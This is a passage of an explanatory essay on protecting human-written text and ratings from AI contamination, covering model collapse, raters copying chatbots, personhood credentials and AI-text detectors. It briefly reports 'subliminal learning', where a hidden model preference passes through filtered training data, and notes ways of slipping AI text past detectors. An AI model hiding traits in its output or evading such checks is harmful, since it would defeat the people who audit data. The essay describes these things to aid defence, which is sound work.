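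This makes sense as a rule for training data. If a nurse generates ten explanations of a dosing rule, throws out nine and corrects the tenth, the result contains some of what the nurse knows. The simple collapse models leave out this kind of selection, which adds information from outside the loop in each round.

Biased selection can also speed up the loss of variety, according to work cited in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026). This might happen if thousands of editors all preferred the same smooth style.

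AI text may also carry traits that no editor could see. Xie and Hu describe experiments on "subliminal learning", in which a model with a preference for owls generated data unrelated to owls. A second model trained on that data also came to prefer owls, even when researchers had filtered the data first. This happened only when both models started from the same base model. Heavy rewriting by a person might remove such a trait, but fact-checking wouldn't.

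### Text from before 2022

Five days after ChatGPT came out, the programmer and artist Kyle McDonald compared older text to steel made before 1945, according to *The New Pre-Nuclear Steel* (2025). Nuclear explosions from that year onwards contaminated new steel with traces of radioactivity, so builders of sensitive radiation detectors looked for older metal, often from sunken ships. McDonald suggested that future AI might similarly need training data collected before 2022.

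Plenty of text written without AI help survives. The Internet Archive has saved a trillion web pages, many of them from before ChatGPT, and Common Crawl has published regular snapshots of the web for well over a decade. C4 and the Pile, two large training collections, date from 2020.

*Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, argues that companies that collected human-generated data early have an advantage over newcomers, who can't rely on a page's date stamp because anyone can change it. Public archives reduce that advantage. They also give better evidence of a page's age than the page itself does, because they record when they made each copy.

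Lab News' *Lab Babble* points out that science needs fairly little of the old steel and that modern steelmaking produces uncontaminated metal anyway. An archive of text lasts even longer than a stock of steel, because copying it doesn't use it up. People can also still write new text without AI, if somebody takes the trouble to keep AI out. They will need to, because no archive contains judgments about anything later, such as the hospital's night-time service, a drug approved in 2025 or what it is like to grow up with a chatbot.

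### How ratings pass on AI's preferences

Ratings can go wrong without any loss of variety. Developers commonly use people's choices between answers to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. If answers A and B score *s*A and *s*B, developers adjust the scores so that 1/(1 + e^−(*s*A − *s*B)) matches the chance that a person prefers A to B. Then they train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. A small but consistent preference among raters can therefore change how the chatbot answers millions of people.

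Suppose a parent asks the hospital's night-time service about a child's fever, and raters compare a blunt answer ("ring the ward now") with a long, soothing one. Unaided raters prefer the blunt answer 55% of the time, but a popular chatbot always picks the soothing one. If one rater in ten copies the chatbot's choice, support for the blunt answer falls to 49.5%, and the developer trains the new model to give soothing answers. Hiring more raters wouldn't help, because the copied choices all favour the soothing answer. If only one rater in a hundred copied the chatbot, support for the blunt answer would fall to 54.5%, still a majority.

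So it matters how many raters consult AI, and published estimates vary. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites an early estimate, made by Veselovsky and colleagues in 2023, that 30% to 40% of crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) relied on AI to produce text. It also cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the research platform Prolific said they had used AI for open-ended questions. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) examined seven surveys and found significantly more AI-generated answers in those run after 2022.

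The most direct measurement is much lower. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used it at least weekly against 712,930 submissions. ChatGPT had contributed to only 1% of the submissions, although 68% of the workers had used it on at least one study. That share did not detectably rise over more than three years.

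These results are mostly consistent. Many workers have used AI at some point, and they are far more likely to use it for some kinds of task, such as summarising a scientific text, than for others. Sehgal and colleagues could observe only ChatGPT use, and 76.5% of the workers said they used another AI service more than once a month, so the true share may be higher. But the study chose weekly ChatGPT users, which probably raised the estimate.

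For preference data, the details are more troubling than the 1%. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's AI detector doesn't check. In more than half, AI supplied content for subjective answers, such as attitudes or preferences. Workers used ChatGPT more often on longer and better-paid tasks, and professional rating work may be more like those tasks than like a five-minute survey. None of these studies measured AI use among the contractors who compare answers for AI companies, so the 1% may not apply to them.

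### Keeping copied answers out

Few people are penalized for using AI. Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues identified, and paid for all 60 in which the instructions had clearly banned AI. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Of these, 44 had noticed AI-written answers, usually from the style or from suspiciously fast work, and only five of the 44 had used a detector. Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI on parts of the survey itself.

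Researchers have tried to keep workers from using AI by issuing warnings, adding attention checks and disabling copy and paste. Workers can still retype AI text when pasting is disabled, and a warning may give some of them the idea of using AI. Developers designed AI detectors for long passages, so short answers give them little text to analyze. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) suggests examining all of a respondent's answers together. Even that would fail for a rating task in which every answer is "A" or "B".

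Checks work better against fully automated respondents than against people who use AI. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a test in which 98% of Prolific participants passed a video attention check, compared with 17% of AI agents. But a person who watches the video can still ask a chatbot which answer is better.

The most promising finding is that just 5% of the workers produced 64% of the assisted submissions. Leaving them out would have cut the overall rate of copying from 1% to 0.4%, so Sehgal and colleagues recommend vetting workers on their record across many studies. A developer would still have to identify the heavy users without access to their chat histories.

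### Replacing the rater

Developers can also remove human raters on purpose. Later in its training, the largest K2-Horizon model attempted tasks such as searching for information or using tools, and a verifier scored the results. When a program can check whether the work succeeded, the score doesn't depend on anyone's taste, and a human rating might only add errors.

For other tasks, which have no such test, a developer can have an AI model compare two answers according to written instructions and train on its choices. This AI feedback is cheap, and the developer knows where it came from, which isn't true of a supposedly human rating that a worker copied from a chatbot. Google DeepMind's comparison of raters suggested that AI feedback may even be better than human ratings for judging factual accuracy. But an AI's choice of which answer patients would rather receive is only a prediction, and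 the developer has to ask some patients to check it.

### What developers still need from people

Supplying text in bulk is a poor reason to set up an enclave. If 1,000 members each wrote 1,000 words a day for a year, they would produce less than 0.01% of the 10 trillion synthetic tokens in the K2-Horizon collection. Developers can get more training out of the human text they already have, and people outside any enclave keep writing.

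AI training does need rare cases, since nearly everyone in the dispute over model collapse expects these to disappear first. Kang and colleagues found that models made larger errors on some words that were common in the test texts but rare or missing in the training data, and no single training set covered them all. Models need information about such cases from the world, but the person who supplies it need not have avoided AI. A nurse's note about a child's unusual reaction to a drug is still valuable if a program corrects the spelling, but it loses its value if the program removes the unusual details, as the AI editors did when they replaced students' personal experience with general argument.

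Ratings of what people want require unaided judgment more strictly than text does, but a modest number is enough. A random sample of 1,000 people measures a preference to within about three percentage points, so a developer could use a small, carefully protected group to check a much larger set of AI or crowd ratings. The group would have to be representative as well as unaided, since a sample of 1,000 retired nurses, for example, would measure the preferences of retired nurses rather than those of the public.

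Developers also need test sets, the questions and texts they hold back to measure a finished model. Shumailov and colleagues could see their models deteriorate because they still had the original human text to compare them with. If an AI writes the test or the answer key, a model that shares its mistakes will score well. Old archives are poor material for new tests because most large models have probably trained on them already. A new test from unaided people has the same weakness once a developer trains on it. Its writers therefore have to keep it out of the training data, and someone will eventually have to write another.

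## How can a website check that a participant is one real person?

A sample of 1,000 people measures public preferences only if it contains 1,000 different people. On an open website, one person can register hundreds of accounts and have a chatbot write a different comment for each. In 2017, bots using much simpler software than a chatbot submitted nearly 18 million comments to a US government consultation on net neutrality, according to *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024).

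Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as many participants. To prevent this, a site has to establish that a human being is behind each account (personhood) and that this person doesn't already have another account there (uniqueness).

### What a CAPTCHA or a passkey shows

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be solvable by people but not by programs. Even a perfect one would show only that a person solved it, because someone with enough patience can solve a new puzzle for every new account. By 2010, attackers could hire people to solve CAPTCHAs for as little as one dollar per thousand, according to Porcelli's *Clear Human Web* (2026). Attackers hardly need to hire people now, since a program Porcelli cites passes every challenge in reCAPTCHAv2, a widely used version, in no more attempts than a person needs.

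A passkey is a login key kept on a phone or computer, which the owner usually unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN. Using one suggests that somebody touched the device, but the same person can make another passkey for another account. Adler and colleagues raise a similar objection to phone numbers, email addresses and hardware keys, because attackers can acquire many of them. A site could instead ask for a selfie with a driving licence, but it would learn far more about the person than it needs, and AI can fake both the face and the licence.

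### From enrolment to a posted comment

Adler and colleagues proposed personhood credentials to get both properties without identifying anyone. They built on research into anonymous credentials, which cryptographers first proposed in the 1980s. Their proposal relies on AI being unable to pass as a person in the physical world or break modern cryptography. An issuer gives each person at most one credential. When people use their credentials, neither the issuer nor the websites can trace them from site to site, even by pooling records.

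Suppose Ana wants to post on the hospital's forum. She first enrols with an issuer, showing it evidence such as a passport, and the issuer checks that it hasn't already given her a credential. Her phone creates a private key, which never leaves the phone, and a matching public key. The issuer then signs a credential containing the public key. In the version that Adler and colleagues sketch, the issuer instead adds the public key to a published list of valid keys.

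The forum now needs proof that Ana holds a private key matching some key on the list. If she revealed which key was hers, every site she visited could recognise her by it. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

In a simple example of such a proof, Ana's private key is a number *x*, and her public key is *y* = *g*^*x*, calculated in a kind of arithmetic where nobody knows a practical way to find *x* from *y*. She picks a random number *r* and sends the forum *t* = *g*^*r*. The forum replies with a random challenge *c*, and Ana answers with *z* = *r* + *cx*. The forum checks that *g*^*z* = *t* × *y*^*c*, which holds because both sides equal *g*^(*r* + *cx*). The answer doesn't reveal *x* because the forum doesn't know *r*.

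Someone without *x* could pass this test only by knowing *c* in advance, which would let them choose *z* first and work out a *t* to fit. Ana can use that trick to hide which key is hers. She answers a challenge for every key on the list, and the challenges have to add up to the number the forum sends. She chooses the challenges for other people's keys beforehand and fakes those answers. The remaining challenge depends on the forum's number, so she needs a real private key to answer it, but the forum can't tell which answer used that key. With millions of keys this would take far too long, so working systems use more compact proofs.

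This establishes that Ana has a valid credential, but not that she is using it here for the first time. To show that, her phone combines her private key with the forum's name to produce a code called a nullifier, and proves that it did so correctly. The same key and site always produce the same code, so if Ana tries to open a second account, the forum receives a code it already has. A shopping site would get a different code, and the two sites couldn't match the codes to each other. The forum could also ban Ana by blocking her code, without learning her name.

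Although the credential is unlinkable, websites can still recognise Ana by her browser or network address. In a related design by Porcelli, the issuer hands out single-use tokens. If Ana collected hers a minute before posting, the issuer and the forum could compare records and guess whose post it was.

Cryptographers have begun to define precisely what proof-of-personhood systems should guarantee. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) does this with "ideal functionalities", which are imaginary, perfectly honest parties that always do the job correctly. A real protocol is secure if an attacker can achieve nothing against it that they couldn't achieve against the imaginary party. The framework covers resistance to Sybil attacks, authenticated personhood, and unlinkability across contexts. It combines personhood credentials from trusted authorities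 with relationship credentials, which people issue to one another as a record of real-world dealings.

A proof of this kind can't make up for a careless issuer. If an issuer enrols Ana twice, both her credentials will pass every later test. A site that accepts several issuers also allows several accounts per person. Porcelli puts the limit at the sum of what the issuers allow, so Ana could hold three accounts on a forum that accepted three issuers, each allowing one. Adler and colleagues accept this because a single issuer for everyone would have too much power.

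### Where uniqueness comes from

An issuer can establish that it hasn't enrolled someone before by measuring their body, checking their documents, asking people who know them, or gathering everyone at the same time.

| Evidence | Whom the site has to trust | How someone might enrol twice |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as an iris or palm scan | The scanner's maker and whoever runs the duplicate check | Disguise, a tampered scanner, or a gap between the check and the record |
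| Government documents | The state and its registries | Papers from two countries, or forged or bought ones |
| Vouching by existing members | The members who vouch | Two social circles that don't know of each other |
| A gathering at a fixed time | The organisers at every venue | An organiser who hands out extra tokens |

A biometric system compares each newcomer with everyone already enrolled, so the chance of a false match grows with membership. If a single comparison wrongly reports a match with probability *f*, a system with *N* members turns away an honest newcomer with probability about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. With 20 million members and one false match per billion comparisons, the system turns away about 2% of honest newcomers. The operator can require a closer match before rejecting anyone, but then more people will manage to enrol twice.

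In *BioBind*, Wang, Wu and Zhang (2026) measured this second kind of error on a database of faces. People who deliberately changed their appearance got past the duplicate check in 1.8% of attempts. If each attempt were independent, someone allowed 50 attempts would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once, so staff need to limit retries. The 1.8% figure applies to faces and isn't an estimate for iris scans.

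Wang and colleagues also show how someone could enrol twice even if every comparison were accurate. A person could start two enrolments at once, so that both checks correctly find no earlier record and the system issues two credentials. Or they could pass the check with a real scan but submit a blank record for storage, leaving nothing for the next check to find. The prototype tied the scan, the stored record and the credential together. It rejected the attacks of this kind that the researchers tried, but they haven't yet joined it to a full duplicate-checking system.

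Identity documents let a credential issuer rely on checks that a state has already made. Many passports contain a chip with digitally signed data, which is much harder to forge than a photograph of a card. But attackers can buy pictures of real people holding up their passports, and a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. About 850 million people have no official identity document.

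Members can also vouch for one another, which requires neither scanners nor governments. In Duniter, a system for running cryptocurrencies, users certify one another under rules about timing and the shape of the resulting network, according to *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025). Other defences rely on the fact that fake accounts can vouch for each other freely but have trouble getting real people to vouch for them. Software can start from members known to be honest and take short random walks along the links between people, which seldom reach fake accounts. Attacks at the edge of the network defeat some of these methods, according to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026). Adler and colleagues think vouching is good evidence that a person exists but weaker evidence that each account belongs to a different person.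 For example, Ana's colleagues and her choir could each honestly vouch for her without knowing that the other group had done so.

The computer scientist John Douceur showed that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, nobody can rule out Sybil attacks except under unrealistic assumptions. "Pseudonym parties" reduce the need for such an authority by relying on the fact that a person can't be in two places at once. Everyone attends a gathering at the same hour, and each person leaves with one token. The cryptocurrencies PopCoin and Encointer admit users this way. The organisers don't need to keep a database of iris scans or passports, but people who work at that hour or live too far away can't attend.

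A patients' group of 30 that meets in a hospital room can see that each participant is one real person. Credentials are useful mainly to enclaves whose members are numerous, far apart or anonymous.

### World ID and the Orb

World, formerly Worldcoin, runs the best-known biometric system. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company that develops it. People look into a sphere called the Orb, which photographs the iris and face. According to Fortune (2026), the system turns the iris pattern into a 12,800-digit code, which it stores on the person's phone.

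World then has to check whether it has scanned the same eye before, without building a central store of everyone's iris codes. Two scans of one eye are never identical, so the check counts the digits that differ between two codes and looks for an unusually small number. Several separate organisations do the counting on encrypted fragments. For example, someone could split the number 7 into 52 and −45 and give each piece to a different computer. Neither piece reveals the 7, but each computer can do arithmetic on its own piece, and the results can be added at the end.

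Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025) lists the outside partners as the company Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, the Korean institute KAIST and a centre at UC Berkeley. It reports that the system can make up to 50 million comparisons a second, enough to check one newcomer against 18 million codes in under half a second. According to the trade publication Biometric Update, the computers return only whether there is a match.

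Wang and colleagues note that the privacy of this check depends on most operators being honest and all of them following the protocol. World stores the same fragments it has just checked, which should prevent the blank-record trick. The Orb is harder to do without, and an older World white paper, in a copy published by World DAO, calls it the only trusted component in the system. Someone who could make an Orb send invented iris codes could presumably enrol people who don't exist. Honest people can also fail the check. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* mentions alcohol and eye disorders as possible causes.

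A site that accepts World ID isn't necessarily checking that each user is a unique person. World offers three levels of assurance, based on a selfie, a government document or an Orb scan, and each company picks the level it wants, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). In October 2026 World made a separate World ID app available in more than 150 countries. The app offers three kinds of proof: Presence, which needs a quick phone check; Attributes, which covers details such as age or nationality; and Human. World describes only Human as showing that someone is a unique person, and it still requires an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*.

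World rebuilt its underlying system in April 2026. Version 4.0 lets people replace their keys and use several devices, and adds single-use tokens meant to make activity harder to link. The company reported more than 18 million Orb-verified people, up from 12 million a year earlier, according to UC Today's *What If You Weren't Actually There?*. Axios puts about 1.1 million of the sign-ups in North America, well under 1% of the population. Tiago Sada of Tools for Humanity reported 150 million uses of the credential at an event covered by Biometric Update, but more than 450 million in a Business Wire release. The two figures may count different things, and neither measures how many people use the credential regularly.

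### Selling to businesses

The company now hopes to earn money by charging the apps that check users, while keeping the service free for individuals. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* also reports layoffs and plans to shrink in most of the company's markets, after regulators in several countries objected to the scans. In July 2026 the World Foundation raised $52 million from a token sale to expand World ID on services such as Zoom, Tinder and Docusign (Dina 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). By October World was offering tools to banks (Singal 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*).

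Many of these customers need to check something other than whether a stranger is unique. According to SecurityBrief, World's Deep Face compares the image signed at the Orb, a fresh selfie and the live video frame to confirm that a Zoom caller is the verified person the others expect. An anonymous forum, by contrast, has to tell participants apart without knowing who any of them are.

Humanity Protocol, a Hong Kong start-up that scanned palms instead of irises, has given up on proof of personhood. Its new "Proof-of-Trust" network lets people prove details such as age, residency or employment eligibility, according to Biometric Update's *Humanity Protocol pivots from Proof-of-Personhood but sticks with palm biometrics*. The company says it has issued more than eight million IDs.

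The company had earlier demonstrated the problem it first set out to solve. It created four Tinder profiles with AI-generated faces and had a program run the chats, with each profile holding more than 100 conversations at once. The profiles attracted 296 matches in two months, and 40 people turned up for a date at the same time and place, where staff told them the truth. The company's retreat suggests that selling proof of uniqueness alone may be difficult, though it doesn't show that palm scans failed to establish uniqueness. This difficulty matters to a public forum that hopes to rely on a commercial issuer.

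### The European identity wallet

States already keep registers of their people, and the European Union is turning those registers into something websites could use. Under a 2024 regulation, every member state must offer a free digital identity wallet by December 2026. The wallet holds identity data that must be unique within the issuing country. Earlier in the year, the European Commission doubted that all member states would be ready in time, according to a Biometric Update headline.

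Even a finished wallet won't give a forum everything it needs. Porcelli explains that any site asking a wallet for proof must register as an official user of the system, under rules that apply from 24 December 2026. Sites can also recognise a person's identity data from one visit to the next if the person presents it in the ordinary way. The wallet can produce a separate pseudonym for each site, but the current design lets people hold several pseudonyms at one site and delete them, so someone banned from the forum could delete one and return under another. The Commission's technical framework keeps a per-person limit as a long-term requirement, but the current design doesn't support it.

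Porcelli proposes putting one registered intermediary between wallets and websites. It would check the wallet and sign a fixed number of tokens without seeing them, like signing a sheet inside a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. A forum could verify the signature, but the intermediary wouldn't recognise the token later. The web part of the scheme uses existing standards. The scheme still needs the wallets, an organisation willing to run the intermediary, and the missing limit on pseudonyms. Without that limit, the same person could keep collecting tokens under new pseudonyms.

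### Reddit's selective checks

In March 2026 the discussion site Reddit chose a lighter approach, asking an account to show that a person is behind it only when something about it looks automated, such as how fast it posts. Accounts that fail may face restrictions. From 31 March, permitted automated accounts carry an "App" label on their profiles. Reddit also removes around 100,000 accounts a day, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026).

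Reddit considers passkeys a good starting point but concedes that they show only that "a human probably did something". It names World ID as an example of a biometric service it might use, and treats government ID as a last resort for countries that require it. Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods* also reports that the company plans no action for now against people who post AI-written text, though individual communities can set their own rules.

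This is a sensible policy for a site that mainly wants fewer bots, because most people never have to prove anything. It would be much less useful to a forum that counts its participants' views, because someone with ten accounts and a passkey for each could pass every check. A careful operator would pace the posts to avoid triggering any checks.

### Renting, selling and sharing

All these methods check the person who enrols, but that person may later let someone else use the credential. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" if services don't limit how often people can use their credentials. People would verify accounts for a fee and then hand them over to AI.

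People can rent out their verified identities, as happened with Idena, an early personhood system. Idena tested its members at the same moment, so that one person couldn't easily take the test for two accounts. Porcelli reports that people then rented their keys to "puppeteers", who could control many identities that had each belonged to a real person. A similar market has long existed for ordinary accounts, though its size is very uncertain. One estimate cited by Adler and colleagues puts underground account registration at between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022.

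Issuers can make credentials expire or ask holders to prove themselves again. World's older white paper describes a face check on the phone, which compares the user with the picture taken at the Orb. This check would work more reliably against someone who steals a phone than against someone who sells their credential, because the seller can look into the camera whenever the buyer needs it. According to World DAO's copy of the paper, the check can't give absolute assurance because an attacker may control the phone.

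Privacy makes credential renting harder to police. If a site can't link Ana's credential to Ana, it can't find out that she sold the use of it or warn other sites about her. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that the guarantees of these systems hold only to the extent that people can't resell or share credentials or have automated agents generate them.

Porcelli argues that a strict limit of one appearance per site still restrains the trade, because people who rent out their place on a site can't use it themselves. That deters people who care about the site, but most residents of Ana's town never intended to post on the hospital's forum, so they would give up nothing by renting out their place. If 300 of them accepted $5 each, a lobbyist could buy 300 voices for $1,500. Without credentials, the lobbyist might be able to fake 300 voices for almost nothing, and 30,000 for little more.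 Credentials therefore limit large-scale deception much better than they protect a small vote that somebody badly wants to win.

### What a verified person can still post

Some systems deliberately let people lend their credentials to AI. World's AgentKit lets an AI agent show that it acts for a verified person, and Porcelli's design admits any program that stays within its owner's quota. This may be enough for a shop, which mainly wants to stop one buyer from taking all the tickets. An enclave would have to forbid such lending, but the credential wouldn't reveal whether Ana or her agent had used the account.

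Verifying that a participant is one real person also doesn't show where her words came from. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a verified person could post misleading AI-generated content, and claim only that it would spread less without fake accounts to amplify it. Porcelli likewise accepts that a machine may have written a page that a person vouches for.

If 300 verified patients each paste in the same chatbot's answer about the night-time service, the forum has correctly counted 300 people, but all their posts omit whatever the chatbot left out.

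## How can anyone show that words and judgments are a person's own?

A forum that has verified that Ana is a real person still can't tell whether she wrote her post. It could run the text through an AI detector, ask for a recording of how she typed it, rely on a digital signature from the device she used, or have her write it in a supervised room without devices. Each method is generally harder to fool than the one before. All four give evidence about where her words came from, but they don't settle whether the judgment behind them is hers.

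### How a detector learns to recognise AI text

Unlike a plagiarism checker, which can show the passage a student copied, an AI detector has no original to show, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out, so nobody can check its result against a source. The detector measures the style of a text, and the reader has to infer from that who produced it.

Pew's estimate of AI text on the web relied on an open version of Pangram's EditLens detector. To train the detector, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025, *EditLens*) collected reviews, stories, educational articles and news from before large language models became widely available in 2022. They had AI models write a counterpart to each text and edit the human texts according to 303 different instructions, from fixing mistakes to adding description.

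The researchers had each text before and after editing, so they could calculate how much the AI had changed it. One of their measures converts both versions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and takes 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the lists. Identical texts score 0, and heavier edits score higher. The researchers treated texts that scored below 0.03 as still human. They then trained a language model to predict the score from the edited version alone. A forum would need this prediction because it would have Ana's post but not her draft.

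A score of 0.4 is therefore a guess at how much AI has changed a text from a draft the detector never had. It doesn't mean that AI wrote 40% of the words, or that there is a 40% chance AI was involved. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) likewise warns against treating a detector's percentage as the share of a text that AI generated.

In its makers' tests, EditLens was 94% accurate at telling purely human texts from those that AI had written or edited. It was somewhat less accurate on emails, which were missing from its training data, and even less accurate on text from an AI model that was new to it. The second weakness matters more now that companies release new models almost every month.

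Pew counted a page as showing signs of AI if it scored at least 0.2. Bestvater and colleagues also ran 62,370 of the pages through Pangram's commercial detector, and the two detectors agreed on 96% of them, but most pages were human-written and easy to agree on. Pew also reports a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, of 0.61. This implies that the detectors agreed on only about half of the pages that either one flagged. That is good enough for tracking a trend, but Bestvater and colleagues caution against treating the result for any single page as definitive.

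### How often detectors are wrong

A detector's false positive rate is the share of human texts it marks as AI, and its miss rate is the share of AI texts it passes as human. Lowering the threshold score for flagging a text catches more AI text but also wrongly accuses more people. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest first deciding how many false accusations are tolerable, then setting the threshold to match. Of the three commercial detectors they tested, only Pangram's could keep its false positive rate under 0.5% without missing much more AI text. An older open detector did little better than chance.

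The research group Epoch AI tested newer versions of three AI-text detectors, from June 2026, on 495 passages that 99 authors had published before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them as AI-written, while Originality.ai wrongly flagged 4% overall and 10% of the fiction. All three caught nearly every passage that an AI model wrote from a simple request. But when a model first read five samples of an author's work and imitated the style, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the passages overall and about a quarter of the scientific ones. Anyone with a few old essays can ask a chatbot for this kind of imitation.

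Detection accuracy also depends heavily on the subject. In Pangram's own tests, version 4 caught more than 99% of AI text and wrongly flagged 0.004% of human documents, or about one in 24,000 according to The Decoder. But *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) found that Pangram caught only 36% of mathematical proofs written by leading AI models. Pangram had left mathematics out of its evaluation. When the researchers lowered the threshold so that the detector flagged 0.1% of human passages, it caught 87.5% of the proofs, so much of the failure came from the cautious default setting.

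AI-edited text is even harder to detect. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, tested the open EditLens model that Pew used. It caught 91% of human texts that AI had edited, but its false positive rate was 5%, which is far too high for accusing anyone. Their editing instructions came from the team that built EditLens, which may have made the test easier. In their collection, fully AI-written text had an unusually varied vocabulary, but AI editing hardly changed the variety of a person's vocabulary. Detectors trained only on fully AI-written text may therefore miss edited text.

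People can also disguise AI text by editing it themselves. When experts revised AI-written passages, the EditLens score fell in 89% of cases. If Ana rewrites a chatbot's objection in her own style, the score will probably fall too.

### Writers who use English as a second language

The best-known criticism of AI detectors is that they mistake non-native English for AI writing. According to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), this criticism rests on a 2023 study of seven detectors, one of which marked nearly 98% of English-test essays by Chinese students as AI-written. The detection company Turnitin replied that in its own data, the gap between native and non-native writers appeared only in texts shorter than 300 words.

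More recent evidence is more favourable to the leading commercial detectors. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, examined applications to an American master's programme, including essays from before ChatGPT. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of those earlier applicants, and Pangram from 0.3%. They found no sign that GPTZero made this mistake more often with international applicants or those who had taken an English test.

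Many free detectors are still unusable for this purpose. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 openly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native writers from 2018 to 2022, and false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. They also tested a version of each manuscript that a professional human editor had corrected. After the editing, one detector's false positive rate rose from 25% to 32% and another's fell from 17% to 8%. Since both versions were human work, these detectors were partly measuring how polished the writing was.

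The retired nurse posts through a translation program, and Pangram's documentation for version 4.1 lists AI translations among the texts the detector isn't meant to assess. A flag on her post would therefore be no evidence of whose ideas it contains. Many forum posts are also too short to assess. Pangram (2026) set a minimum of 75 words for version 3.1.

### Why a cleaner enclave makes more false accusations

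Suppose a forum receives 10,000 posts, 10% of them written by AI, and uses a detector that catches 95% of AI posts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. The detector flags 950 of the 1,000 AI posts and 90 of the 9,000 human posts, so humans wrote about 9% of the flagged posts. Now suppose an enclave with committed members receives 10,000 posts, but AI wrote only 0.5% of them. The same detector flags about 48 of the 50 AI posts and about 100 of the 9,950 human posts, so humans wrote about two-thirds of the flagged posts.

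The detector hasn't become any worse. There are simply fewer guilty posts to find and slightly more innocent ones to flag by mistake. If *p* is the share of posts that AI wrote, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of accusations that are false is

*f*(1 − *p*) / (*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*)

The table keeps *d* at 95% and shows how much depends on *f*.

| AI share of posts | False positive rate | AI posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Accusations that are false |
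|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 950 | 90 | 9% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 48 | 100 | 68% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 48 | 50 | 51% |
| 0.5% | 0.004% | 48 | fewer than 1 | under 1% |

At the rate Pangram gives for version 4, the problem almost disappears. But verifying such a low rate for patients' forum posts would take tens of thousands of posts known to be written by humans. Epoch AI's test found no errors in 495 passages, which is consistent with a rate of either 0.004% or 0.5%.

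Regular members are also tested repeatedly. If the false positive rate is 0.5% and errors are independent, someone who writes 100 honest posts has a 39% chance of at least one false flag. In practice, the errors will probably fall on the same few people, whose natural style resembles a chatbot's. An enclave can reasonably question a member about a flagged post, but it would need other evidence before expelling anyone.

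### Recording how someone writes

Writing software can record every keystroke and when it was made, or save successive versions of a document. A moderator replaying Ana's record might see that she typed 240 words over 35 minutes, deleted her first paragraph and pasted nothing. People usually pause between sentences and make changes when they compose a text, and type more steadily when they copy one. The moderator could reasonably infer that Ana composed her post as she typed.

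A keystroke record shows Ana's typing, though, not the thinking behind it. She could read a chatbot's answer on her phone and type it into her laptop, pausing naturally as she reads. She could also install a program that enters prepared text at a human pace, with mistakes and corrections. Even an honest record has gaps. During a six-minute pause, she may have been weighing an argument, making tea or asking a chatbot. And if she had discussed the hospital's plan with a chatbot the evening before, the record would begin after the most important influence on her judgment.

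Process records are better at catching careless copying than at proving independent work. A single paste of 240 finished words is hard to explain away. Process records also help writers whom a detector has wrongly flagged, because they can show a month of drafts that would have been tedious to fake.

Ratings leave even less to record. A worker who chooses between two long answers in four seconds can't have read both, but one who takes four minutes may have read both carefully or waited for a chatbot to compare them.

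Recording people's keystrokes can also harm deliberation. The log preserves sentences they deleted, and they may write more cautiously if a moderator can read those too. Typing rhythm is distinctive enough to help identify people, so a forum that admitted Ana through an anonymous credential could undo her anonymity by collecting her keystrokes.

A moderator can also ask Ana why she thinks night-time errors matter more than slow replies, or what would change her mind. If she pasted her post without reading it, she will struggle to answer. But a person can understand and sincerely defend an argument that a chatbot gave her, so good answers show that Ana has made the argument her own, but not where she got it.

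### Signing content at its source

A digital signature uses the same pair of keys as the credentials that identify a unique person. Software calculates a hash of the text, a short code that changes if even a comma is altered, and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text. If an independent service has added a timestamp, they can also confirm that the text existed by a certain date.

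Camera makers use cryptography to sign photographs as they are taken. The signature connects the file to a particular camera, and viewers infer that the scene was in front of the lens. That inference can be wrong even when the cryptography works. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a user found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode would sign an image that another camera had taken.

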